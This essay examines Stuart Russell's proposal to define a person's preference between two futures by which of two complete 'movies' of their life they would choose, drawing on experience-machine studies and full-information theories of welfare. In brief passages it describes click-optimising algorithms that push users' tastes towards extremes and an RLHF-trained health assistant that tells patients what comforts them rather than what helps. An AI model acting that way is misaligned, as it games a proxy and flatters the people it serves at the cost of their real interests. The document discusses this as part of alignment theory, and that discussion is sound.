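# Defining human preferences by a choice between two movies of one's life

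## Preference as a choice between two movies of one's future life

The two-movie test is a thought experiment for defining a person's preference between two futures. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed it in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about how people might keep control of very capable artificial intelligence. On page 26 he asks the reader to imagine watching two movies, each showing a life the reader might lead, in "sufficient detail and breadth" that each "constitutes a virtual experience". He holds that a reader who had watched both could say which life they prefer or "express indifference". This answer is what Russell means by the person's preference between the two lives.

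A life trajectory is one complete way a person's life could go, including everything the person might care about. The viewer is the person who watches the two movies, and the verdict is the viewer's answer for one pair of trajectories.

Russell needed to define "preference" because his proposal for AI rests on it. Designers have usually given machines a fixed objective to pursue. He thinks this becomes more dangerous as machines become more capable, since people can rarely write down everything they care about. Page 173 of the book sets out three principles instead, which Russell repeats in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. A machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible; the machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are; and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. If "preference" meant only what people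 click on, a machine that followed these principles would give people whatever they click on. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell describes social media algorithms that pursue clicks and end up pushing users' tastes towards extremes, where users are easier to predict.

Preferences in Russell's sense are "all-encompassing" and cover anything the person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future, including other people. Altruism, on page 24, means giving other people's well-being a lot of weight when comparing futures. Russell also prefers the word "preferences" to "values", which in ordinary speech suggests a moral code. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels, who edits the magazine *Noema*, recounts arguing that no single conception of the good life exists for machines to adopt. Russell answered that nobody he knows of in the field thinks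 otherwise, and pointed to a passage of his book in which machines learn to predict which life each person would prefer. The test therefore applies to one person at a time, and it does not settle what to do when two people's preferences conflict.

### The preference relation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". A preference always compares two options, so liking the sea is only a preference if it means liking the sea more than something else, such as the mountains.

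In the usual notation A ≻ B means that the person prefers A to B, and A ∼ B that the person is indifferent between them. A third symbol, A ≽ B, covers both cases: A is at least as good as B. Four properties, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them, usually count as part of what these words mean:

- if A ≻ B, then not B ≻ A (nobody prefers each of two things to the other);
- if A ∼ B, then B ∼ A;
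- A ∼ A;
- if A ≻ B, then not A ∼ B.

None of the four guarantees that a person stands in any of these relations to a given pair. Someone comparing life in a convent with life in a circus might prefer neither and still not find them equally good. If they were indifferent, adding one happy afternoon to the circus life should make them prefer it. If they still prefer neither, the two lives may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. Russell's wording leaves out this possibility, since his viewer either prefers one life or expresses indifference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) finds the same assumption in utility functions, the numerical scores that decision theorists use to represent how good each outcome is for a person. Summing up someone's value judgements in one score assumes that different values always trade off against each other and that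 the person can always compare outcomes.

A person's stated preference is what they say they prefer, and their revealed preference is what their choices show they prefer. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford imagines talking at length about his taste in music while a guest opens his Spotify account and finds 847 hours of Taylor Swift in the past year. Economists tend to trust the listening history over what he says.

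The two methods reflect a dispute about what preferences are. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, describe behaviourism as the view that preferences are only a way of re-describing what people do. They defend mentalism, the view that preferences are as real as electrons and other things that scientists cannot observe directly. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, argues for keeping an essentially behavioural interpretation of preferences.

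The verdict in the two-movie test doesn't fit either method neatly. It has the form of an answer, like a stated preference, but nobody has ever given it, because it is what the person would say in a situation that never arises. Russell acknowledges in note 22 to his second chapter (page 301) that real choices between futures never come in full detail and that nobody gets to savour the futures first. The choice being hypothetical need not count against the definition, since people can say which season they would keep if they could have only one, though no one will ever make them choose.

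Russell leans towards mentalism. He writes of "underlying" preferences that behaviour reveals imperfectly, but on page 177 he adds that a preference with no effect on any choice, actual or hypothetical, would probably be meaningless. So he still has to connect preference to choice, but he can define it by a choice between two movies of one's future life instead of by the choices people make in daily life.

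### Why everyday choices do not define preference

Too many other things affect what people do for their choices to define their preferences. When the Go champion Lee Sedol lost to the program AlphaGo, he played one or more moves that guaranteed his defeat. Russell argues on pages 232 and 233 that the sensible reading is that Lee wanted to win but could not work out how. If choices defined preferences, those moves would imply that he wanted to lose.

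Living well is a far harder problem than Go. Russell estimates that a person makes about twenty trillion choices of muscle movement in a lifetime. He illustrates the scale with a computer a billion trillion trillion times faster than the world's fastest, which in a year could list every possible sequence of English words only up to eleven words long. Nobody picks the best of all possible lives, so people's preferences can't simply be read off their behavior.

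Even a person who stops to think may be unable to answer, for reasons Russell separates on pages 235 to 237. One is that people may not know their own tastes. Some people rank the durian above all other fruits, and others liken it to sewage. Russell had deliberately not tried it before the book came out, and did not know which group he would join. He could have found out by tasting it, and comparing his DNA with that of durian lovers and haters might have helped, but thinking harder would not have told him.

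People can also hesitate for a different reason, which is that their ability to calculate is limited. A Go player who wants only to win may see two board positions in full and still not know which to prefer, because the player can't work out what each position would lead to.

Options can also be too vague. A careers adviser offers Alice, who is about to leave high school, a choice between "librarian" and "coal miner". She may not know how she feels about coal dust compared with book dust (the durian problem), and she cannot work out how to make the best of either career (the Go problem). The job titles also leave out nearly everything that would decide the question, such as whether the local mine has a future. In terms of probability (note 22), each title stands for a range of complete futures, some likelier than others, and Alice also has to assume that she would act as well as possible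 within each one.

The wording of the test addresses these problems. Each movie is detailed and broad, so the viewer judges a particular life rather than a job title. It also shows how that life turns out, so the viewer doesn't have to work that out. And because it is a virtual experience rather than a plot summary, the viewer can taste the durian before answering. If the viewer still hesitates, there must be another cause. The lives may be equally good or incomparable, or the viewer may have no settled preference.

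*Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of the book, objects that a person could live too many possible lives for anyone to take in. Even an enormously powerful computer would have to group and simplify them, and it is unclear where it should start. This doesn't undermine the definition, because the test compares only one pair at a time and nobody has to be able to carry it out. Russell also expects that in many cases a clear preference would emerge long before the movies were complete. The objection does raise a real problem for using the definition, because any machine that predicts which movie a person would prefer will work from summaries, and a summary can omit the one feature that would have decided the preference.

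The movies also remove chance. Alice's real options are gambles, while each movie shows a life that is certain to happen. Russell (2022) later restated his view in *If We Succeed* in terms of "preferences among lotteries over complete futures", where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. Such preferences contain more information than choices between movies, which rank lives but do not show how much better one is than another. Alice needs to know that if she is weighing a safe, dull career against a small chance of a splendid one.

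### Choices as evidence

Russell still treats everyday choices as evidence of preferences. On page 236 he writes that choices between thinly described options give "indirect evidence of underlying preferences" but do not constitute them. Inferring preferences from such choices requires some account of how the person chooses, and easy cases are the safest place to start. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Russell offers someone a lump of coal or a $1,000 bill. If the person takes the money, it would be absurd to conclude that they wanted the coal and chose the money by mistake. He calls this assumption, that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one, "minimal rationality". Without it, the word "preference" loses its meaning. A chess player who resigned every time he could checkmate in one move could hardly count as wanting to win. Russell's assistance games, mathematical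 models in which a machine helps a person whose goals it has to infer, depend on this kind of evidence.

Harder cases are already common in AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's ratings of their answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that researchers have spent years refining how to learn from such ratings but have put almost no effort into whether the ratings express preferences at all. One of its examples is a health assistant that learns to say what patients find comforting in the moment instead of what helps them over time. Russell's definition can handle that example, because the rating is evidence about a passing reaction, and a patient who had watched both futures might well choose the one with the blunter advice. The definition has more difficulty with another doubt the paper raises, "whether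 the preference existed at all before someone went looking for it".

### A strong claim and a weaker one

Russell introduces the test to explain a factual claim, that an adult has "roughly consistent preferences over future lives". He separates this from the claim that people behave rationally, which he thinks no theory of beneficial AI should assume. The two claims differ because people can want reasonably coherent things but be very bad at getting them.

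He then concedes that he may not need even this much. If the aim is only to keep intelligent machines from causing a catastrophe, it is enough that adults can recognise a catastrophic future when somebody describes it in great detail.

The weaker claim is enough for preventing disaster, which requires only a rough sorting of futures into the terrible and the rest. People can do that sorting even if their finer preferences are inconsistent. Russell's example, on page 27, is someone who prefers plain pizza to pineapple, sausage to plain, and pineapple to sausage. No pizza will satisfy this person for long, but a robot can safely act on the preference for any of the three over no pizza. Neither of Alice's careers is a catastrophe, so a machine can't use the weaker claim to help her choose between them. It can advise her, or balance her interests against someone else's, only if the strong claim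 holds at least for the lives she is choosing between.

The weaker claim is very plausible for Russell's examples on page 235, which are near-term extinction and humans kept in battery farms. It is less secure for disasters that feel pleasant. Russell's 2022 essay describes a possible future in which humans are a race of "lotus eaters", growing steadily feebler as machines take over running civilisation. People today may call that future undesirable, but a viewer who lived through it as a virtual experience might find it a contented life. They would then have to decide whether to judge it by the standards they held before the movie or by those they acquired while watching it.

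### What Russell admits, and what he leaves open

Russell asks on page 174 whether humans have preferences "in a meaningful or stable sense", and admits that the concept is an "idealization" from which real people depart in more than one way. Nobody is born with adult preferences, so they must change over time. He means an idealisation of the kind engineers use. (In ethics the word often means replacing a person's actual preferences with those the person would have under better conditions.) On page 186 he describes how engineers calculate with perfectly rigid beams, which do not exist. The results are good as long as real beams bend only a little. Under heavy compression a slight bend produces more bending, and the calculation fails. He is discussing mathematical proofs about AI there, but his definition of preference can be judged the same way, by where real people depart from it and whether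 the departures stay small.

"Meaningful" and "stable" are separate requirements, and each includes several others. A viewer could give the same verdicts every time and still have circular preferences, like the pizza eater, or could rank lives perfectly one day and quite differently a few days later. Some doubts concern the screening: what a movie has to show, whether the viewer should be the person as they are or a better-informed version of them, whether one mind can take in two whole lives, and whether memory and the order of events distort the comparison. Other doubts concern the verdicts: whether many of them fit together into a ranking, whether people who choose between written lives choose the same way twice, and whether the viewing uncovers a preference or produces one. A life also changes the person who lives it, so someone may judge the movies differently after ten years of that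 life than they did at the start. And since no one will ever screen the movies, a machine would have to infer the verdicts from what people do.

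## What each movie has to show

Russell wants each movie to cover everything the viewer might care about, including other people's lives and events long after the viewer's death. He also wants it to be a virtual experience of a life the viewer might lead. These demands conflict, because people care about many things they will never experience.

### Two lives that feel the same

Suppose Nora marries Daniel in both of her movies. They live together for forty years and she dies content. In one life Daniel is faithful, but in the other he hides a second relationship the whole time and Nora never suspects anything. Everything she sees, hears, thinks and feels is the same in both lives.

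If each movie shows only what Nora would experience, the two movies are identical, so she expresses indifference between them. Russell's definition then implies that she doesn't care whether her husband is faithful or just good at lying. If someone asked Nora today, she would almost certainly say she does care.

Let (e, f) stand for a life trajectory, where e is everything the person experiences and f is everything else, such as what a partner does on business trips or what happens after the funeral. A movie of only the person's experiences shows e but not f. The trajectories (e, f₁) and (e, f₂) therefore produce identical movies, and the person has to be counted as indifferent between them, (e, f₁) ∼ (e, f₂), whatever f₁ and f₂ contain. If the person cares about something in f, these movies can't reveal that preference.

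The obvious fix is to add a narrator who tells Nora what she couldn't have seen. She can then prefer the life with the faithful Daniel, but she is no longer simply experiencing the life, since the Nora who lives it never hears a narrator. The narration also makes her miserable as she watches an anniversary dinner that she enjoys in the life itself. If she rejects that life, it may be because Daniel deceives her in it or because the movie was painful to watch.

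The narrator could wait until both screenings are over before revealing which Daniel was which. That keeps the information from affecting Nora's experience of the movies, but her verdict then depends on a single sentence, which she could have responded to without watching either one. The virtual experience still helps with questions like whether she would enjoy durian, but it doesn't help settle how much she minds a betrayal she never discovers.

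Russell's wording on page 26 of *Human Compatible* allows for a narrator, since each movie is "describing" a future life, in breadth as well as detail. A note to his seventh chapter (page 314) makes this reading hard to avoid. He imagines someone who prefers outcome A to outcome B but can't achieve A alone, and who would rather have B than get A with a machine's help. The machine should then not help, unless perhaps it can do so undetectably. Russell adds that people may "have preferences about undetectable help" too. Suppose a climber wants to reach a summit unaided, and a robot secretly repairs the route the night before. The climb feels the same with or without the repairs. If the climber's objection to secret help counts as a preference, as Russell allows, then a movie has to include how things came about as well as how they felt.

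### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick devised the best-known thought experiment about facts of this kind. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) reprints his 1974 version, in which neuropsychologists can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank with electrodes attached. Nozick asks whether you should plug in for life. He expected nearly everyone to refuse, and many philosophers have taken the refusal as strong evidence against hedonism, the view that a life is good for the person living it only because of its pleasures. One thing Nozick thought people would miss, quoted in *Experience Machine* (2016), is being able "to do certain things, and not just have the experience of doing them".

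The viewer in the two-movie test is briefly inside something very like Nozick's experience machine. Russell uses virtual experience to find out what people want, but Nozick's case suggests that people also want something that no virtual experience can contain. The viewer could not tell a movie of a novelist's real life from a movie of the same life in the machine's tank.

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) tested whether people care about the difference by surveying four first-year classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each student read one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's scenario, 66 (about 84 percent) chose reality.

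Status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are, might explain that majority instead, since everyone who reads Nozick's scenario starts out in reality. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard therefore reversed the scenario. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he told undergraduates who had never studied philosophy that their whole lives so far had been a computer program, and asked whether they wanted to unplug. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 54 percent chose reality. The figure was 13 percent when the real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 50 percent when it was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, even if it is virtual. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he suggested that aversion to risk may also play a part.

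According to Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, each version had only 24 participants, so the 54 and 50 percent results differ by one student. De Brigard also didn't give any group Nozick's original scenario for comparison. As Rowland points out, his reversal makes the machine the status quo, so status quo bias remains but now favours the machine.

Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking students about someone else's choice. In his scenario, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must choose one permanently, and he won't remember choosing. About 55 percent of the students thought the machine would be best for him.

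Rowland replies that Boris's machine life is also far more pleasant. Someone can value reality for its own sake and still think this much extra pleasure outweighs it. So he rewrote the story to make the two lives equally long and equally happy, and gave it to 81 people online. This time 73 of them said Boris should choose the real life.

Rowland gave people no way to answer that the lives were equally good, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, this mistake is serious enough to undermine the study. It is a flaw, but Rowland also asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. Indifferent people would also have split roughly evenly. A better reason for caution is that people give up nothing by choosing reality in his version, so anyone who suspects that it might matter slightly has a reason to choose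 it. The result is therefore good evidence that most of them care about reality to some degree, but very weak evidence of how much. Even a slight preference for reality is a problem for a movie made only of experience, which can't bring out any preference between lives that feel the same.

Part of what people value in reality is other people. In his 2018 survey, Weijers offered 140 Americans a personal machine in which they would meet enhanced versions of everyone they loved but no real people. About 42 percent said they should accept. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would be out of reach either way, and 68 percent of this group said they should accept. Both surveys offered the same experience, but only in the first could people still be with their real family and friends if they declined.

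Status quo bias could affect the two-movie test if one movie continues the viewer's present life and the other begins somewhere new. It isn't obvious that the viewer should try to correct for it, because a preference for the familiar movie could come from a wish to stay with current friends or from a reluctance to change anything at all. Russell's definition ought to count the wish, but the reluctance looks more like an error.

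### Strangers on trains and the time after death

Daniel's affair is at least part of Nora's marriage, but people also care about things that have almost no connection with their own lives. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions and her fears of failing. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, although he knows that they will never meet again and that his desire won't last. A movie of Parfit's life would not show her after they part, so a movie of everything he cares about has to include her later life too.

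The movie also has to continue after the person's death. One of Parfit's strongest desires is that Venice never be destroyed, even after he dies. A virtual experience can't reproduce that part of the desire, because he won't be experiencing anything by then, so the movie would have to show what happens to Venice.

There is no natural limit to what the movies would have to show. Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, collects even more remote desires from the philosophical literature, such as wanting people in the 29th century to flourish or wanting the number of atoms in the universe to be prime. To cover these, a movie of one life would have to become a record of the whole world. Russell's later phrase "complete futures" describes such a record better than "a future life you might lead". Even a complete future wouldn't cover Lukas's last example,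 a wish that Napoleon's favourite colour was blue, because that wish is about the past.

One could restrict the movies to facts about the viewer's own life, but it is hard to say which facts those are. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to the same book, imagines being an exile who can never hear from his children. He thinks his own life would not go worse if an avalanche killed one of them, but it would if they did badly because he had brought them up badly, since he wanted to be a successful parent and failed. So even a movie confined to the exile's life would have to show what happens to children he never sees again, and why.

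Such a restriction would also exclude the stranger on the train and much of what Russell calls altruism, which Russell could hardly accept. Parfit draws the line for a different purpose. He wants to say what makes a life go well for the person living it.

### The future one prefers and the life that is better for one

Suppose two more of Nora's movies concern her brother, who has a long illness. In one, she gives up work she loves and nurses him for twenty years. In the other, she keeps her career and he spends those years badly cared for in an institution. Nora watches both and prefers the future in which she nurses him, though she says it would be the worse life for her. She is not confused, and Russell himself says (page 24) that it can be "perfectly rational" to want a life of self-denial for the sake of others.

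If the preferred future were by definition the better life for the person who prefers it, Nora would have made no sacrifice, because she would have chosen what was best for her. Philosophers have raised this objection against theories on which a person's welfare (how well their life goes for them) consists in getting what they want. Parfit raises a related objection. He imagines meeting a stranger who has an apparently fatal disease and wanting him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger is later cured without Parfit's knowing. If every satisfied desire is good for the person who has it, the cure made Parfit's life go better. He finds that implausible and limits the relevant desires to those about one's own life.

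Lukas accepts the conclusion that Parfit rejects. In his theory, each satisfied desire benefits a person and each frustrated desire harms them, in proportion to the desire's strength, and the value of a life is the total. He knows this sounds odd, but argues that the alternatives have problems too. One alternative counts a desire only if the person becomes aware that it has been satisfied. This excludes the cured stranger, but it also excludes the harm to a businessman in an example from Thomas Nagel, who never finds out that his wife is unfaithful, his children despise him and his colleagues mock him. Someone who thinks that Nora is worse off with the lying Daniel therefore can't dismiss the stranger merely because Parfit never hears about the cure.

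Lukas doubts that active effort makes the difference either. He imagines that Parfit encourages the stranger, sets off to enrol in medical school and chokes to death on a chicken bone. Years later, the memory of Parfit's kind words lifts the stranger out of despair, and the stranger takes the medicine and is cured. Parfit tried to bring about the cure and succeeded, but people who thought the cure was irrelevant to his welfare before will probably still think so.

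That last example is less convincing for a life's work. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines spending fifty years trying to save Venice, which a flood destroys after his death. He thinks one can defend either claiming or denying that this makes his life a failure in a way that was bad for him. But he finds it hard to see why anyone would deny it without assuming that only experience matters.

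Adding up desires leaves Lukas some room for self-sacrifice. Twenty years of nursing would frustrate many of Nora's wishes, for sleep, travel and interesting work, and the total could be lower than in the life she turned down. But an example from Parfit raises a problem for this approach. He describes an addictive drug that gives no pleasure and causes no pain as long as the supply lasts, which is guaranteed. Every morning the addict wakes with an overwhelming desire for an injection and satisfies it at once. On a theory that adds up desires, satisfying this desire every morning makes the addict's life better. Hardly anyone would want this life, and Parfit concludes that it is more plausible to look at "global" preferences, which are about a whole life, or a part of one considered as a whole.

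The two-movie test asks for preferences of this global kind, but a verdict should be read as a judgement about welfare only if the viewer considered nothing but their own life. A viewer could answer "Which future do you want?" and "Which life would be better for you?" differently after watching the same two movies. Russell's definition uses only the answer to the first question. A machine that followed Nora's verdict would help her nurse her brother, which might or might not make her own life better.

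Experiments on the experience machine mostly concern welfare. Weijers and Rowland asked people what was best for Boris, telling them to ignore his family and society. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats an answer such as "I cannot ignore my husband and son" as a failure to follow the instructions. But it is a good answer if the question is which future someone prefers. Surveys that exclude such reasons probably understate how far people's preferences extend beyond their own experience.

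### What a movie can leave out

Nobody could watch a record of the whole world, and even a movie of one person's life would have to leave things out to be short enough to watch. A detail can safely be omitted if no way of filling it in would change the viewer's verdict. The colour of Nora's kitchen is probably such a detail. But to apply this rule, an editor has to know what Nora's verdict would be with each detail filled in, and those verdicts are the preferences that the movies were supposed to reveal. So the method is circular for anyone who shortens the movies, though Russell's definition avoids this problem as long as it refers to movies with nothing missing.

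Letting the viewer decide what to see doesn't solve the problem. Nora can ask to see more of anything that interests her, but after watching forty happy years she has no reason to ask where Daniel goes on Thursdays. An editor who knows where he goes will include it only if he also knows that she cares about fidelity. An editor who cares more about gardens might leave it out to show more of the garden.

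Russell expects that a clear preference will often emerge early in the viewing. He adds on page 237 of *Human Compatible* that even when a plot summary doesn't tell someone which life they will prefer, there is still a fact about it, "based on who you are now". His expectation is convincing when the lives differ enormously. A viewer can reject life in a human battery farm without seeing the details. It is less convincing when one missing fact could reverse the verdict. An hour into the movie, Nora may clearly prefer life with Daniel to life alone, but that could change when the narrator mentions Thursdays. Russell's answer works only if the remaining details are ordinary, and a viewer can't tell that from the part already shown.

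One detail can matter a great deal in these experiments, since mentioning a prison was enough to make most of De Brigard's students reject reality. People also fill gaps in a scenario with their own assumptions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 34 percent of those who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's study resisted something the scenario had told them to assume, for instance by worrying that the machine would malfunction. Someone watching a shortened movie would presumably fill gaps too, by guessing about Daniel's Thursdays. Written life stories, which researchers can actually give to people, leave even more to guess.

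## Who watches the movies: the actual person or a better-informed one

A complete movie of a life shows its viewer far more than anyone knows when choosing a job or a spouse. The two-movie test therefore already idealises people, since it replaces what they want today with what they would want after seeing how two lives turn out. But it adds only information, so the viewer could still be in a bad mood, reason badly or have wishes they are ashamed of. One could correct for these too.

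Suppose Owen, a 24-year-old cellist, can watch movies of two lives he might lead. In one he becomes a famous soloist who spends two hundred nights a year in hotels and loses touch with nearly everyone he grew up with. In the other he teaches music at a school in his home town, where he has close friends and a choir. If someone asks him today, he picks the soloist's life at once. After watching both movies, he picks the teacher's. If he could then spend several centuries reading philosophy and arguing about how to live, he would become indifferent, because he would conclude that a person can live equally well in any circumstances. On Russell's definition Owen prefers the teacher's life, but it isn't obvious that the choice he makes just after watching the movies is the one that should count.

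Philosophers have long used a similar definition of what is good for a person. Full-information accounts define it as what the person would want if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who held that if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one, moral considerations aside, that option is better for them. Sobel uses examples to show why actual desires seem a poor guide. A woman may desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it and yet love it at the first bite. These accounts concern a person's own good, whereas Russell's preferences can be about anything, but both have to specify whose preferences count, the actual person's or those of a better-informed version of them.

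### Better information and the same desires

Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, starts from Hobbes's view that people call good whatever they desire. He considers only what a man desires for its own sake and for himself. A man may want champagne that he knows will disagree with him. Sidgwick explains that the bad effects, though "fore-seen", are "not fore-felt", so they don't deter him. Other desires disappoint once satisfied. Prudent people also learn to stop wanting what they can't get, such as perfect health or fine weather, without thinking it any less good. Sidgwick therefore turns from what people desire to what they would desire if they thought they could get it and had a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what having it would be like.

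Russell's movies supply that forecast, including how each life would feel. Owen already knows that soloists travel a lot, but he hasn't felt what it's like to arrive at the two-hundredth hotel of the year.

Sidgwick then considers a life that changes a man's desires for the worse, so that he never regrets it and dies as contented as a pig "when he might have been something better". His lack of regret does not prove that he chose well. So Sidgwick suggests that a man's good on the whole is what he would want now, if he foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every course open to him "at the present point of time". The viewer gains information but keeps his present desires, and the verdict concerns the whole of his own life. This answers a question that Russell's lotus eaters raised. Someone who came to enjoy their feeble, pampered future during the screening should still judge it by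 what they cared about beforehand. (Whether anyone could watch so much and keep their old cares is a separate problem.)

Sidgwick found it "somewhat paradoxical" to claim that people mean anything as elaborate as this formula when they talk about a man's good, though he accepted it as a way of making their vague meaning precise. Its attraction was that it relied only on facts about what someone would desire, without a value judgement. But he thought it closer to common sense to define a person's good as what they would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason. The two definitions could differ over a man who wants revenge when reconciliation would serve him better. Full information might not change his desire, and then only the second definition could rule it out.

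Richard Brandt also relied on information alone, but used it more actively. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he calls a desire rational if it survives "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind at the moments when they bear on the desire. Nobody may praise, scold or reward the person during this process, because any change has to come from the facts. Suppose Owen wants to be a soloist largely because his father sneered at music teachers. Whenever he feels the desire, he reminds himself of this and of the happy music teachers he has met. Brandt would call the desire irrational if it fades and rational if it persists, regardless of its origin.

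Brandt's viewer knows much less than Russell's, because Brandt allows only information supported by the science and public evidence of the person's own time. Owen could learn how few cellists become soloists and what those few say about their lives, but he couldn't see his own future. However, Brandt's therapy might remove a desire that the movies would leave alone, since Owen could watch both movies and still hear his father's voice whenever the school appeared.

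### Advice from a better-informed self

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, changes the question as well as the viewer. He imagines A+, a version of a person A who has full factual information and unlimited powers of thought and imagination. A+ then has to say "what he would want his nonidealized self A to want" (quoted in Metapsychology's review of Railton's collected essays, *Facts, Values, and Norms*). In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse, so he wants Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

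The new question matters because full information can give people tastes that their ordinary selves lack. An Owen who knew every cello performance ever given might find the school choir unbearable and choose the concert hall for himself. But he could still want the ordinary Owen to want the school, because the ordinary Owen would love that choir. Railton therefore keeps the actual person's circumstances and make-up fixed, and the verdict is about that person's life. Russell's wording doesn't separate the two questions. If watching forty years of concerts turned Owen into a connoisseur, he might choose a life that suits the connoisseur better than the cellist who has to live it. Russell could avoid this by having the viewer choose on behalf of the person who hasn't seen the movies.

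An adviser also needs to care about the person he advises. A vastly better-informed Owen might look at the young cellist with pity or boredom. Railton deals with this by having A+ consider what to want if he were in A's actual condition. That gives A+ a personal stake in the answer, but it doesn't guarantee he will respect A's odder tastes.

Railton (2003), in *Facts and values*, first published in 1986, limits the discussion to non-moral goodness, which includes "what kinds of lives are good to lead". He wanted this kind of goodness to consist in natural facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that the analysis can hardly achieve all its goals. Owen's case already shows one difficulty. There may be a fact about what A+ would advise, but only after someone has decided exactly what A+ is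 like.

David Lewis, in "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), changed the viewer less but looked at what the viewer would value instead of what the viewer would want. For Lewis, to value something is to want to want it. An addict who hates craving a drug wants the drug but doesn't value it. On Lewis's theory, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it when we imagined it as fully as possible. Sobel points out that Lewis's viewer must be able to imagine options with complete accuracy but need not know every truth, presumably because many truths make no difference to what an option would be like. Lewis also writes about what "we" would value, so his theory is more about people like the speaker than about any one person's life.

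Suppose Owen has seen both movies and wants the teacher's life, but is slightly ashamed of wanting it. He wishes he were the kind of musician who would give up everything for the concert hall. Russell would say that Owen prefers teaching, while Lewis would say that he values the soloist's life, because that is what he wants to want. It isn't clear why Owen's shame should outrank his wish to teach, since the shame may also come from his father. The philosopher Michael Smith, whom Sobel cites, argues that theories which base reasons on desires have no rationale for favouring higher-order desires, which are desires about what to want, over whichever desire is stronger.

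### Why correct a person's attitudes at all?

*Why idealize?* (Enoch, 2005) challenges all full-information accounts. If you want to know the time, you have a good reason to replace a flat battery in your watch, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, every reading would be correct and a flat battery wouldn't matter. Full-information accounts hold that a person's attitudes make things good for them, so they need to explain why those attitudes should be corrected first. If the reason is that uncorrected attitudes might miss what is good, then something is already good for the person whatever their attitudes, which contradicts the account.

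One reason to use the better-informed person is that corrected attitudes give more plausible results. Enoch replies that a theory needs some rationale beyond getting the right answers, or the correction is ad hoc. Lewis suggested another reason, that idealising follows ordinary practice, since people who are unsure about a job try to imagine it more fully. Enoch thinks this habit makes most sense if people assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent truth about value for them to discover. But he exempts philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value. Sobel says that Lewis, Brandt and Railton all offered their theories in that spirit, so the exemption covers much of what Enoch set out to attack.

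Russell is in an even better position, because he was defining preferences for designing machines, not offering a theory of what makes things good. But he still faces a practical version of the challenge. If Owen asks a machine to help him become a soloist and it steers him towards teaching, Owen can fairly ask whose preferences it is serving.

Sobel has a reply that would help here. He argues that someone with a false idea of an option doesn't, in a sense, desire that option as it really is. Owen wants the soloist's life as he pictures it, with the applause but without the hotels, and no such life is on offer. The movies correct his picture, and then he decides whether he wants what he sees. Sobel compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have the person cleanse their palate between flavours, make sure they are equally hungry each time and vary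 the order. They can design the test without knowing or caring which flavour will win. They are trying to be accurate about what each flavour is like to eat, which is an ordinary fact, not a fact about value.

An anonymous referee objected that the taster in the ice cream case may have wanted an enjoyable flavour all along, and so learns from tasting only which flavour would satisfy that desire. The philosopher Donald Hubin builds a theory on this idea, in which only the basic desires that people actually have carry authority. On Hubin's view, Owen may have wanted the soloist's life only for the admiration, and been wrong about what he would have to give up for it. Sobel answers that Enoch can't use this point, since Enoch thinks that favouring basic desires needs a justification too. This is a fair reply to Enoch, but it gives no reason to prefer Sobel's theory to Hubin's. The two theories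 differ when a movie gives its viewer a new basic desire. If Owen had never cared about children and the movie gave him a love of teaching them, only Sobel's theory could count that desire.

Accuracy also leaves open how vividly to present each fact. A patient who needs a heart operation might watch a truthful film of the surgery and refuse it. Few people would conclude that he never really wanted the operation. Sobel could answer that the patient will be unconscious, so the film shows him something he will never experience. That answer doesn't help with Nora, who minds Daniel's affair even though she will never experience it. A narrator could tell her about the affair in one sentence or show it to her for an hour. Both would be accurate, but she might forgive Daniel after one and not the other.

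Enoch also argues that idealising undermines the main attraction of these theories, which is that they tie a person's good to the person as they actually are. Sobel replies that travellers happily ask local people which restaurants are good, and it would be strange if they found the resulting desires alien. A parent who says "try it, you might like it" is appealing to the child's own tastes. People can also feel alienated from their actual desires, as addicts do, so deferring to all of those desires would not protect the connection. Sobel's reply is convincing for small corrections, because someone who learns about a better restaurant is still the same person. An Owen who has argued with philosophers for several centuries has a much weaker claim to speak for the 24-year-old Owen.

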